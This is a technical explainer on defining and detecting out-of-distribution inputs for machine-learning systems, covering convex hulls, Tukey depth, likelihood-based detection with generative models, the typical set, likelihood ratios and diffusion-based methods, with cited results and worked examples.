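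*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper whose contributors include engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, notes that a drawback of methods based on neighbours is their reliance on a distance that can be hard to define in high dimensions. Detectors for images therefore usually measure distances between a model's learned features instead of between pixels.

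### The convex hull

The second geometric definition uses a boundary, the convex hull, which is the smallest convex region that contains every point in a data set. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In any number of dimensions, it consists of all weighted averages of the points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines interpolation as making predictions inside the convex hull of the training examples and extrapolation as making them outside it.

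The hull is a stricter boundary than the range of each parameter, which EASA uses to define outliers. The ranges form a box around the data, and the hull excludes the box's empty corners. The difference is large in high dimensions. With 50,000 training points and 3,072 independent coordinates, about 88% of new points from the same distribution fall within the range on every coordinate, but almost none fall inside the hull.

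For photographs, the hull also fails to separate ordinary images from strange ones. An equal average of two photographs in the dataset is always inside the hull, even though it looks like a double exposure, with a faint version of each scene. A new, ordinary photograph is nearly always outside the hull.

### How many points it takes to enclose a new one

In high dimensions, most of the volume of a solid shape lies close to its surface. The part of a ball within 99% of the radius from its center contains 98% of the volume in two dimensions, 37% in 100 dimensions and about 4 parts in 100 trillion in 3,072 dimensions. A new random point in the shape is therefore almost certain to be near the surface, where the convex hull of the existing points is unlikely to contain it.

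Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, studied random points in a *d*-dimensional ball. They showed that one can draw about 2^(*d*/2) points, apart from factors that grow much more slowly, before some point is likely to fall inside the hull of the others. A sample needs at least that many points before its hull is likely to contain a particular new point, so the required sample size grows at least exponentially with the dimension.

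Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid (1992), in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, calculated how many random points a *d*-dimensional cube must contain for their convex hull to fill most of it and so enclose most new points. The number grows as about 2.136^*d*, which is roughly 10^33 points for 100 dimensions and more than 10^1,012 for 3,072.

If the data points are random corners of the cube, the number needed grows only as 1.213^*d*, or about 240 million for 100 dimensions. Testers who choose extreme values therefore enclose far more of the input space with the same number of examples, but with 3,072 dimensions they would still need more than 10^257 examples.

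### Experiments on image data

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested images, which might be easier to enclose than random points in a cube. They used images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs), and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. Each image was reduced to either a central patch or a shrunken version. The share inside the hull fell roughly exponentially as they included more pixel values, and became negligible long before they reached the full image.

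They then repeated the test on learned features. ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, turns each image into 512 numbers, and they picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random.

| Collection | Inside the hull, 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Using all 512 features could only lower these shares, because a point outside the hull on 30 coordinates is also outside it on any set that includes them. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that current models practically always extrapolate. The same models classify most test images correctly, so being outside the hull cannot be a useful warning of failure.

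### Intrinsic dimension and the dispute over interpolation

The main objection is that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. If a camera only turns from left to right, its angle determines all 3,072 numbers in each image. The images then form a curve through the input space, with an intrinsic dimension of 1, so one might expect a modest number of them to enclose the new ones.

Data with a low intrinsic dimension may still have new points that fall outside their convex hull, because the data can lie on a curve. Points on a circle, for example, have an intrinsic dimension of 1. The hull of any number of them is a polygon, and a new point on the circle always lies outside it, even if it is between two data points that nearly touch. Balestriero and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. When data lay on a one-dimensional curve that wound through more and more dimensions,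 exponentially more points were needed for the hull to contain new ones. Data in a flat four-dimensional subspace did not show this growth. The relevant dimension for the hull is therefore that of the smallest flat space containing the data.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull should be measured after straightening the curve. On a circle, this means describing each point by its angle, which puts the new point between its neighbours. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a ten-class version of CIFAR, and examined the 128 activations in the last layer before the output. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed these activations into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstructed the activations from them. If the classifier was as accurate with the reconstructed activations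 as with the originals, the compressed version had kept the information needed for classification.

Four or eight dimensions were enough, and better classifiers needed fewer. In these low-dimensional spaces, nearly all test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images, so by this measure the networks were interpolating.

The high share inside the hull is weaker evidence than it appears, since tens of thousands of points in so few dimensions will enclose most new points anyway. Even Balestriero and colleagues found about 90% inside with ten features. They also warned that reducing data to fewer dimensions can hide extrapolation. They applied eight common reduction methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, where every corner is outside the hull of the others, and the resulting two-dimensional pictures no longer showed this.

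The 16-number version gave the more useful result because only about half of the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare hull membership with distance as predictors of correct classification. Distance to the nearest training image was the better predictor. Images inside the hull but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified, while those just outside it but close to a training image were usually classified correctly. Some distance measures gave a different result for the weakest networks on CIFAR-10. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so the study provides little evidence about entirely new kinds of input.

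The two sides disagree about whether networks interpolate, mainly because they compute the convex hull of the training data in different coordinates. They agree that an input's position inside or outside the hull does not reliably predict whether a network will be right.

### Extrapolation in work from 2026

*On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) still defends the older view that networks cannot extrapolate, claiming that a network learns nothing about inputs outside the support of its data. It cites the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that for any continuous function, some network can match it as closely as desired on a closed and bounded region. The theorem guarantees nothing beyond that region, but this does not prove that the network fails there. The support also differs from the hull. A new photograph from the same source as the training data is within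 the support, even though it lies outside the hull of the photographs collected so far.

*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves that reliable extrapolation is possible under certain conditions. Standard guarantees add a penalty to the model's error for the distance between the training and test distributions. If each of *d* coordinates runs from 0 to 1 in training and from 0 to 1.1 in testing, this penalty grows in proportion to 0.1√*d*. More training data does not reduce it, so the guarantee soon becomes useless as *d* increases.

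Adcock and colleagues instead assumed that the function the model has to learn is holomorphic, a very strong form of smoothness, and that its dependence on later coordinates weakens quickly enough. Given enough data with little noise, suitable models can then reach any desired accuracy throughout a box larger than the training region, whatever the distribution of test inputs inside it. Because later coordinates have less influence, the box can extend further along them, in some cases without limit. Adcock and colleagues call this a "blessing of high dimensionality".

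In experiments on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on simulated fluid flow, errors on inputs outside the training distribution kept falling as the training data grew, though more slowly than errors on inputs inside it.

This result applies better to physical simulations than to image recognition. A classifier's correct answer jumps from "runway" to "no runway" instead of changing smoothly, and pixels have no natural order of declining influence. The result still shows that whether a model will fail on an input depends on the function being learned as well as the input's position.

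### A point between two clusters

The hull can also fail in two dimensions. Koopman illustrates this with a graph of training data in two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. Point A lies between the clusters and might represent a damp road after rain. Point B lies far from both clusters and might represent ice or a flood. Koopman considers both points out-of-distribution and warns that a model could arbitrarily treat the damp road as fully dry or fully wet.

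The hull contains both clusters and the empty space between them, so it includes A and excludes B. Distance to the nearest training point would flag both, since A is much farther from its nearest neighbour than the points within a cluster are from theirs. Separate hulls around each cluster would also exclude both, but somebody would have to decide how many clusters there are. In high dimensions, each of these hulls would again exclude almost every new point.

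### Tukey depth

The hull only separates points inside it from points outside it. Tukey depth ranks points from the centre of the data outwards. On a line, a point's depth is the smaller of the share of the data at or below it and the share at or above it. The median has a depth of about one half. In the runway example, visibility was below 2 km in 0.8% of approaches, so a visibility of 2 km has a depth of about 0.008.

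In two dimensions, one draws a line through the point, counts the data on each side and turns the line until one side contains as few data points as possible. The share on that side is the depth. With more dimensions, a flat surface called a hyperplane replaces the line, and each side is a half-space:

depth(*x*) = the smallest share of the data in any half-space that contains *x*

Depth improves on the earlier definitions because it does not depend on the units or direction of the axes and can detect rare combinations. A slanting line might separate the misty middays from the other approaches, so approach D could have a low depth even though both of its values are common. But like the hull, depth handles clusters poorly. If Koopman's two clusters are compact and equally large, a point midway between them has a depth of about one half, which makes it the most central point.

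A point outside the hull has a depth of zero, because some half-space contains it and none of the data. In high dimension, nearly every new point lies outside the hull. *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2018) proved that a single hyperplane can separate a random point from a very large random sample. For 10,000 points with 3,072 independent, uniformly distributed coordinates, the paper's formula puts the chance of failure below 1 in 10^28.

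Tyukin and colleagues wanted to use this to correct errors in existing AI systems. A simple added unit could recognise one input the system had got wrong and leave its other answers unchanged. The same property is a disadvantage when ranking unusual inputs, because depth cannot distinguish an ordinary new photograph from an image of pure noise when both have a depth of zero.

More data would not break the tie in practice. Dyer and colleagues used the same depth in their proof, but measured it on the whole distribution instead of a sample. For most points in the cube, this true depth is roughly 1 divided by 2.136^*d*. It still differs from point to point, but with 3,072 dimensions it is around 10^−1,012. The smallest non-zero depth in a sample of 50,000 is 1 in 50,000.

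A team could break the tie by considering only half-spaces whose boundaries are perpendicular to a coordinate axis. A low depth would then mean only that an input has an extreme value on at least one coordinate, which is true of almost every input with 3,072 independent coordinates.

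## Low probability and atypical inputs

Density avoids two weaknesses of the convex hull and Tukey depth. Density is low for the damp road between Koopman's two clusters because few training points are near that image. It can also differ between two new images that both have a depth of zero.

Under this definition, an input *x* is unusual if *p*(*x*) ≤ λ, where *p* is the density of the reference distribution against which a team judges its inputs and λ is a threshold. The team might set λ so that 95% of ordinary inputs have a density above λ. Christopher Bishop proposed screening neural network inputs this way in 1994. The team cannot estimate the density for 3,072 pixel values by counting examples in boxes, so it needs a generative model, which learns a distribution from examples and can produce new examples from it.

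### How a model assigns a density to an image

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, goes through an image's pixel values in a fixed order. At each position, a neural network estimates the probability of each of the 256 possible values from the values before it. The probability of the image is the product of the probabilities given to its 3,072 actual values. After a few pixels of blue sky, another pixel of nearly the same blue is easy to predict, so plain areas contribute high probabilities.

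The product is extremely small, so researchers report bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, divided by the number of coordinates. Fewer bits mean a higher probability. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 values of each coordinate would need 8 bits per dimension.

A normalizing flow, such as Glow, uses an invertible function *f* that turns an image *x* into a list *z* of equally many numbers. Training adjusts *f* so that these lists follow a simple distribution, usually a standard normal. The density of the image is then:

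log *p*(*x*) = log *p*_Z(*f*(*x*)) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

The first term measures how ordinary *z* is. The second measures how much *f* stretches the space around *x*. If *f* doubles every length on a line, it maps an interval of *x* to an interval of *z* twice as long. Both intervals have the same probability, so the density at *x* is twice the density at *z*.

Both kinds of model learn by maximum likelihood, so training raises the average log density of the training images. In this literature, "likelihood" means the density or probability that a model assigns to an input. Because total probability must remain 1, raising it for the training images should lower it elsewhere, so one would expect unfamiliar images to have low likelihoods.

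### House numbers with a higher likelihood than photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found the opposite. They trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, images of house numbers. They trained another on FashionMNIST, images of clothing, and tested it on MNIST, images of handwritten digits.

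| Training collection | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, new images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

The first two rows differ by 1.075 bits per coordinate. Over 3,072 coordinates, this adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house-number image has a density around 10^994 times that of a typical photograph.

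The whole range of SVHN likelihoods was higher, so a few extreme images did not cause the result. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, two other kinds of generative model, behaved the same way. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and stopping the training earlier would not have helped either. However, a model trained on SVHN did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

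Researchers measure OOD detection with the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 50%. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) used low likelihood to separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 8.3%, as reported in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*.

The trained models still generate images that resemble their training photographs rather than house numbers. Any explanation therefore has to account for images that have a very high density but are almost never generated.

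### The typical set

A standard normal distribution with 3,072 independent coordinates has the same property. Its density is highest at the centre and falls with distance *r* from the centre in proportion to e^(−*r*²/2). The squared coordinates average 1, so *r*² is about 3,072 and a random point lies about 55 from the centre, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The natural log of the density is lower there than at the centre by *r*²/2, or about 1,536, but no sample of realistic size will contain a point near the centre.

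The reason is the difference in volume. A thin shell at half the usual distance has e^1,152 times the density of an equally thin shell at the usual distance. But its volume is smaller by a factor of 2^3,071, or about e^2,129, so its probability is lower by a factor of about e^977.

The typical set is the region that holds almost all the probability, and in this example it is the shell at about 55. Its definition uses the entropy *H*, which is the average of −log *p*(*x*). Information theory defines the typical set for sequences of independent draws, and for a single input the condition becomes:

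|−log *p*(*x*) − *H*| ≤ ε

In the normal example, −log *p*(*x*) has a standard deviation of about 39 units, and its value at the centre is about 39 standard deviations below its average. The centre fails the condition because its density is too high.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed this explanation for the house numbers and based a test on it. The test compares the likelihoods of new inputs with those of the training data, and rejects inputs whose likelihoods are too high or too low. They reported that it detected the OOD collection in several of the difficult cases. Simply reversing the old rule, to reject only high likelihoods, would raise the AUROC for SVHN from 8.3% to 91.7% but lower it from 100% to 0% for random noise, which has low likelihood.

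The test works best on a batch of inputs. Suppose that photographs average 3.5 bits per dimension with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that images from a new source average 2.9 with the same spread. A single image at 2.9 is unremarkable because it is only one standard deviation below the average for photographs. The average of 25 such images is five standard errors below, which is strong evidence of a different source. Serrà and colleagues point out that this restricts the method to batches of inputs of the same type. It would not suit an aircraft's runway detector, which has to judge each image as it arrives.

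Even with an exact density, the test can miss a single strange input. In the standard normal distribution, the point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 is at exactly the usual distance from the origin, so it passes, although a real sample would have about half its coordinates below zero. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also started from the mismatch between the typical set and the region of high density, but their test checks for more than a usual likelihood. It transforms an input into a sequence that should resemble white noise (unrelated random values) and rejects the input if the sequence does not, as would happen with a long run of ones.

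Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, doubt that the typical set is the right standard. Their example is a long series of tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The typical set contains series with close to 75% heads and excludes the all-heads series, although that is the most probable one. Replacing one typical series with the all-heads series would give a set of the same size with a slightly higher probability, so small size and high probability do not single out the typical set. Its distinguishing feature is that its members are almost equally probable, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why this should matter for detecting unusual inputs.

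### Why simple images have high likelihoods

The house numbers are somewhat like the points near the centre of the normal distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues found in their 2018 paper that SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same average pixel values, but that SVHN varies less around them. Summed over all pixels, the variance in the first colour channel was 49.6 for SVHN and 61.9 for CIFAR-10, with similar differences in the other two channels. They derived an approximation in which lower variance leads to higher likelihood. They call it crude, and it covers only a simplified version of Glow, but when they moved the pixel values of images towards mid-grey, the likelihood rose, as the approximation predicts.

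Fog also makes an image greyer. A model trained on clear landing approaches could therefore assign a foggy approach a higher likelihood than a clear one, even at a visibility of 600 m, which is outside the runway detector's ODD.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, attribute the effect to entropy. If *q* is the distribution of the new images and *p* that of the model, then:

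average of log *p*(*x*) over *q* = −*H*(*q*) − KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly *p* describes *q*. If the new images have low entropy, their average likelihood can be high despite a large mismatch. A Glow model trained on SVHN needed 2.057 bits per dimension for new SVHN images, so at least 0.33 of the 2.389 bits that the CIFAR-10 model needed must come from mismatch. That is about 1,000 bits per image, but the lower entropy of the SVHN images outweighs it.

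Serrà and colleagues tested how an image's complexity affects its likelihood. They started with images of random noise, replaced blocks of pixels with their average colour and gradually enlarged the blocks until each image had a single colour. The likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose at each step. They then estimated the complexity of ordinary images by the size of their compressed files. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the likelihood was below −0.9. Compressed file size alone would have detected OOD images about as accurately as the likelihood did.

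The correlation does not explain why training produces such a model. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and transformations that are not specific to the training images. A flow's layers repeatedly predict one part of the image from another, and *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) describes how successive layers adapt to each other in this task. The rule that neighbouring pixels have similar colours, for example, helps predict photographs and works even better on smooth images of house numbers.

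This explanation suggests changing the layers to favour the content of the image over local detail. When Kirichenko and colleagues did this, for example by forcing the information through a narrow bottleneck, detection improved, but the models assigned lower likelihoods to data from their own training distribution. This is good evidence that the failure depends on the architecture as well as the images. It also means that a model that fits the data better by the usual measure, likelihood, may be worse at detection.

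### Whether a perfect model would make the same mistake

If the typical-set explanation is right, the true distribution of photographs could have a high density at an image of a house number. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible because they would not expect even unlimited samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution to include a house number. House numbers should therefore lie outside the distribution's support and have zero density, which would make the model's high density there an error. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* made a similar case in 2019, with an example of a badly fitting model whose density is highest at a value that is very unusual in the data.

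The error can be tiny as measured by the training objective. Suppose there are a million possible photographs, all equally likely, and 100 house-number images that never occur. A model moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability from the photographs to the house numbers, divided equally among them. Each house number now has a probability of 1 in a million, slightly more than any photograph. But the model generates a house number only once in 10,000 images, and its average log-likelihood on photographs falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156. The error would be hard to notice from samples or the usual test score.

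This works only if the OOD images occupy a far smaller volume than the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues think this is plausible because many more combinations of pixels produce a textured image than a smooth one, but they acknowledge it is hard to verify.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) connects the volume to the intrinsic dimension around an image, which is the number of directions in which images can vary locally. For example, suppose a three-dimensional model has two separate clusters. The main cluster is a thin sheet that extends 1 unit in two directions and 0.0001 in the third. The other is a thread that extends 1 unit in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two, and it receives only 1 in 1,000 of the samples. The thread's volume is 10,000 times smaller, so its density is about 10 times as high. If simple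 images lie along such threads, they can have high densities but almost no probability.

Kamkari and colleagues therefore treat an input as ordinary only if its likelihood is high and the model's distribution around it extends in enough directions. For a flow, they estimate the number of directions by counting those in which a small change in *z* noticeably changes the image. On SVHN images tested against a CIFAR-10 model, the AUROC rose from 6.3% with likelihood alone to 93.6% with both conditions. For MNIST images against a FashionMNIST model, it rose from 7.3% to 95.1%.

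These figures are somewhat optimistic. Many pairs of thresholds produce the same rate of false alarms, and the calculation uses the pair that detects the most OOD images. A team without examples of those images would not know which pair to use.

Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the explanation because images generated by the model also have lower likelihoods than the OOD images. That observation does not rule out the error Zhang and colleagues describe. In the example with a million photographs, nearly everything the model generates is a photograph, and every photograph is less probable than a house number. In both accounts, the anomalous region has high density and negligible volume.

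They also share the assumption that photographs and house numbers do not overlap, which Zhang and colleagues call reasonable but untestable. If there is overlap, a less accurate model can be better at detection. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model was less accurate (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but better at detecting photographs of celebrities from the CelebA collection (an AUROC of 98% against 96%).

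### Density depends on the coordinates

If misestimation is the whole problem, a perfect model would solve it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it would not:

1. An input is only one representation of the thing that a team wants to judge. The same scene could be a grid of pixel values, a compressed file or a list of features.
2. An invertible change of representation keeps all the information. With unlimited data and a perfect model, it should therefore not affect whether the scene counts as anomalous.
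3. Density does change with the representation. It rises where the change pushes points together and falls where it spreads them apart.
4. Suitable changes can produce almost any ranking of the inputs by density.
5. A perfect density model therefore does not determine which inputs are anomalous, unless someone also justifies the choice of representation.

The third premise is the standard change-of-variables formula, which normalizing flows also use. For an invertible function *f*, the new density at *f*(*x*) equals *p*(*x*) divided by |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|.

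A single normal variable shows the consequence. Its density at 0 is 90 times its density at 3, so 3 looks unusual. Replacing each value with its cumulative probability, the share of the distribution below it, turns 0 into 0.5 and 3 into 0.99865. The interval from 0 to 0.1 shrinks to a length of 0.040, while the interval from 3 to 3.1 shrinks to 0.0004. Denser regions shrink less, by exactly the amount needed to even out the density, so the new values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Every value then has a density of 1, so a density threshold cannot separate any of them, and the typicality test accepts them all because every log density equals the average.

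The same procedure works in many dimensions if one transforms the coordinates in turn, each according to its distribution given the earlier ones. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, within mild limits, changing one coordinate is enough to give every point a chosen density. For any two points in two or more dimensions, there is even a continuous, invertible change that swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution the same. Converting images into a standard normal distribution, as Glow does, therefore does not determine which of them are unusual.

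### Whether some coordinates are more natural

One objection is that nobody would use such contrived transformations. A team could measure density in the data's original units, such as camera pixel values or kilometres of visibility.

Switching between ordinary measurement scales can also change which inputs have low density. A meteorologist might record visibility or how strongly the air weakens light, which is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the visibility. If visibility is uniformly distributed from 1 to 10 km, all readings have the same density in kilometres, but on the other scale the density at 1 km is a hundredth of the density at 10 km. Poor visibility therefore looks unusual only on the second scale, although both are natural choices. For images, manufacturers choose how a camera converts light into numbers, and a small effect on the density at each coordinate can multiply over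 3,072 coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh construct an image in which most pixels are nearly black and a few are white. A person would find the white pixels unusual. But the nearly black pixels are spread over a range of shades with 1,000 times the volume of the white range, so white pixels can be far rarer and still have the same density. The density rule and the typicality test both miss the white pixels and flag pixels of a certain dark grey.

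The choice of coordinates is therefore part of a density-based definition, and Le Lan and Dinh want developers to state and justify it. Their argument does not rule out that density works in well-chosen coordinates. Rarity in EASA's sense depends less on this choice, though a team must still choose the interval. For example, the share of approaches with visibility below 2 km remains 0.8% on any scale, provided the limit is converted too.

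Zhang and colleagues' stronger reply is that a change of coordinates cannot move a point into the support of a distribution. If images of house numbers have zero density under the distribution of photographs, they have zero density in every representation. Le Lan and Dinh respond that adding any normally distributed noise, however slight, makes the density positive everywhere, so the two supports overlap. The models used in practice also assign some probability across the whole input space, so a team using one cannot rely on zero density to identify out-of-distribution inputs.

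### Likelihood ratios

Dividing one density by another removes the dependence on coordinates:

score(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *p*_background(*x*)

A change of coordinates multiplies the training and background densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. The background distribution is a guess about where anomalies come from, and a low ratio means that the input has higher density under the background than under the training distribution. Scoring by density alone is equivalent to using a uniform background. A distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates may not be uniform in another, so measuring density in pixel coordinates implicitly chooses a background.

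Ren and colleagues trained a background model on randomly altered copies of the training images in 2019. Serrà and colleagues used a general image compressor instead. If it stores an image in *L*(*x*) bits per dimension, their score is:

*S*(*x*) = −log₂ *p*(*x*) − *L*(*x*)

with both terms in bits per dimension. A high score means that the image is unusual. Suppose the trained model needs 2.4 bits for a house number and the compressor needs 1.9, while a photograph needs 3.5 and 4.0. The house number is cheaper for the model, but it scores 0.5 and the photograph scores −0.5. (The compressor figures are illustrative.)

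Their results with Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, show where the correction helps:

| OOD images | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, *S* |
|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 2.4% | 100% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 95.0% |
| CelebA | 62.1% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% |

The gains are largest for images much simpler than the training photographs. The photographs in CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are about as complex as the training ones, and on Tiny ImageNet the correction lowered an autoregressive model's performance from 64.2% to 58.9%.

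Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled method and not just a repair for bad densities. The Neyman–Pearson lemma supports this when the source of the anomalies is known, because the ratio is then the most powerful test. When the source is unknown, it has to be guessed, and performance depends on how good the guess is. Tests by Kamkari and colleagues suggest that the guesses have been fitted too closely to the best-known failures. For a model trained on SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, plain likelihood reached 98.7%, compared with 77.1% for the compressor correction and 30.2% for the ratio of Ren and colleagues.

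### Diffusion models

Image generation has largely moved to diffusion models. They learn to estimate clean images from copies with different amounts of random noise added. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step.

Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, found that in diffusion models, too, an image's complexity strongly affects its likelihood, through the steps with little noise. They proposed a likelihood ratio that corrects for this effect. In the same year, Graham and colleagues proposed a method that does not use likelihood. It adds noise to an image, has the model remove the noise, and measures how far the result is from the original. A model trained on photographs should be worse at restoring unfamiliar images.

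Kamkari and colleagues compared these approaches on a single diffusion model per training collection:

| Score | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN images | CIFAR-10 model, CelebA images | SVHN model, CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6.4% | 36.0% | 99.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 82.9% | 55.3% | 32.6% |
| Reconstruction | 87.6% | 63.0% | 98.4% |
| Likelihood and intrinsic dimension | 94.4% | 64.8% | 99.6% |

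The likelihood failed for SVHN almost exactly as it had with Glow, so a better image generator was not enough to fix the problem. The ratio may look worse here than it should, because Kamkari and colleagues had to adapt it to a different type of diffusion model. CelebA remained difficult for all four scores.

In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) replaced the single score with a list of statistics. Their method, DISC, adds several levels of noise to an image and compares each noisy version with the model's denoised estimate. It measures differences in pixel values, local structure, textures, spatial frequencies and the features of a trained network. It also measures the stability of the model's internal representations. DISC then passes the whole list to an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random values and treats a point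 as unusual if it takes few splits to separate it from the rest.

With ImageNet as the training distribution, DISC averaged an AUROC of 74.0% over five OOD collections, while the best of ten classifier-based detectors reached 65.3%. With CIFAR-10, DISC reached 82.6%, slightly behind three of those detectors, the best of which reached 84.2%. On numerical tables, DISC used only the reconstruction error and a check on whether the order of the values was preserved. It averaged 86%, compared with 84% for reconstruction error alone.

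The larger advantage was in distinguishing different kinds of OOD image. A small network trained on labelled examples of each kind identified the right one 62.0% of the time for ImageNet, compared with 33.7% when it instead received the scores of all the other detectors. For CIFAR-10 the two results were nearly equal, at 71.3% and 70.8%, so several ordinary scores can sometimes provide the same information.

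DISC requires more computation than a detector that runs a network once, because it denoises each image at many levels. People also have to choose the representation. Jaziri and colleagues advise choosing statistics according to the kinds of change that matter in a given application, and do not claim that theirs are the best for every data set.

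## Out of which distribution, and different in what respect

Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on its source, as with the landing approaches in Spain and Norway. Distance and density are properties of the input itself, so they are only evidence of that source. This evidence is often weak when there is a single measurement, but with thousands of coordinates it can be nearly conclusive, even if the two sources differ in a way that doesn't matter in practice.

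### Two sensors with overlapping readings

Suppose a working sensor produces readings with a standard normal distribution, and a faulty one produces readings centred at 1 with the same spread. A reading of 0.5 has a density of 0.352 under both distributions, so the reading alone is not enough to tell which sensor produced it. If both sensors are equally common, the most accurate rule for classifying single readings assigns those below 0.5 to the working sensor and those above 0.5 to the faulty one. This rule is right 69% of the time.

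An OOD reading does not have to be unusual. A reading of 0 from the faulty sensor is OOD, even though the working sensor's density is highest at 0. The working sensor gives a reading of −3 or lower only about once in 740 readings, but such a reading is still in-distribution.

The probability that a reading *x* is OOD also depends on how common the other source is. If a share π of all readings comes from it, Bayes' rule gives:

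P(OOD | *x*) = π *p*_out(*x*) / (π *p*_out(*x*) + (1 − π) *p*_in(*x*))

For example, a reading of 3 has a density 12 times as high under the faulty sensor as under the working one. But if only 1% of readings come from faulty sensors, the probability that this one does is about 11%. The reference data supply only *p*_in, so the other two quantities have to be estimated or assumed.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors should estimate this probability. In their example, the reference distribution is again a standard normal, and the other source is centred at 2. A detector that uses the exact reference density and treats low density as unusual has an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating higher readings as more unusual raises the AUROC to 92.1%, but this requires knowing that the other source produces high readings.

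### Outside the support

A stricter definition counts an input as OOD only if it lies outside the support of the reference distribution. This makes being OOD a property of the input, because an input is either inside the support or outside it. However, a normal distribution can produce any number, so no reading from the faulty sensor would be OOD.

Even where the support has limits, a finite sample does not reveal them. Suppose none of 10,000 randomly chosen landing approaches has snow on the runway. If snow occurred on 1 approach in 3,300, a sample of this size would have only a 5% chance of containing no snow, so a higher frequency is unlikely. But the sample cannot show whether the frequency is 1 in 100,000 or zero, and snow is in the support only if the frequency is above zero.

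Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that infinitely many distributions are consistent with any finite sample. Their supports can range from exactly the recorded inputs to the whole input space. Choosing among them requires an assumption, such as a minimum width for any gap in the support.

### When a trivial difference is enough

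High dimension creates the opposite problem. Suppose an input has 3,072 independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution in the reference data, and a new source shifts every coordinate by 0.1. The best rule for telling the two sources apart from a single coordinate would be right 52% of the time.

The sum of all the coordinates is much more informative. It averages 0 for the reference data and 307 for the new source, with a standard deviation of about 55 in both cases. A threshold halfway between the averages is 2.8 standard deviations from each, so it assigns a single input correctly 99.7% of the time. For a shift of δ in each of *d* coordinates, the accuracy is:

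Φ(δ√*d* / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With 100 times as many coordinates, a shift one tenth the size is equally easy to detect.

This accuracy depends on knowing the direction of the shift. A detector that measures only the distance from the centre would be right about 58% of the time, because the shift adds about 31 to the squared distance, which normally varies by about 78. A team could learn the direction from examples of both sources, but it rarely has examples of the source it is worried about.

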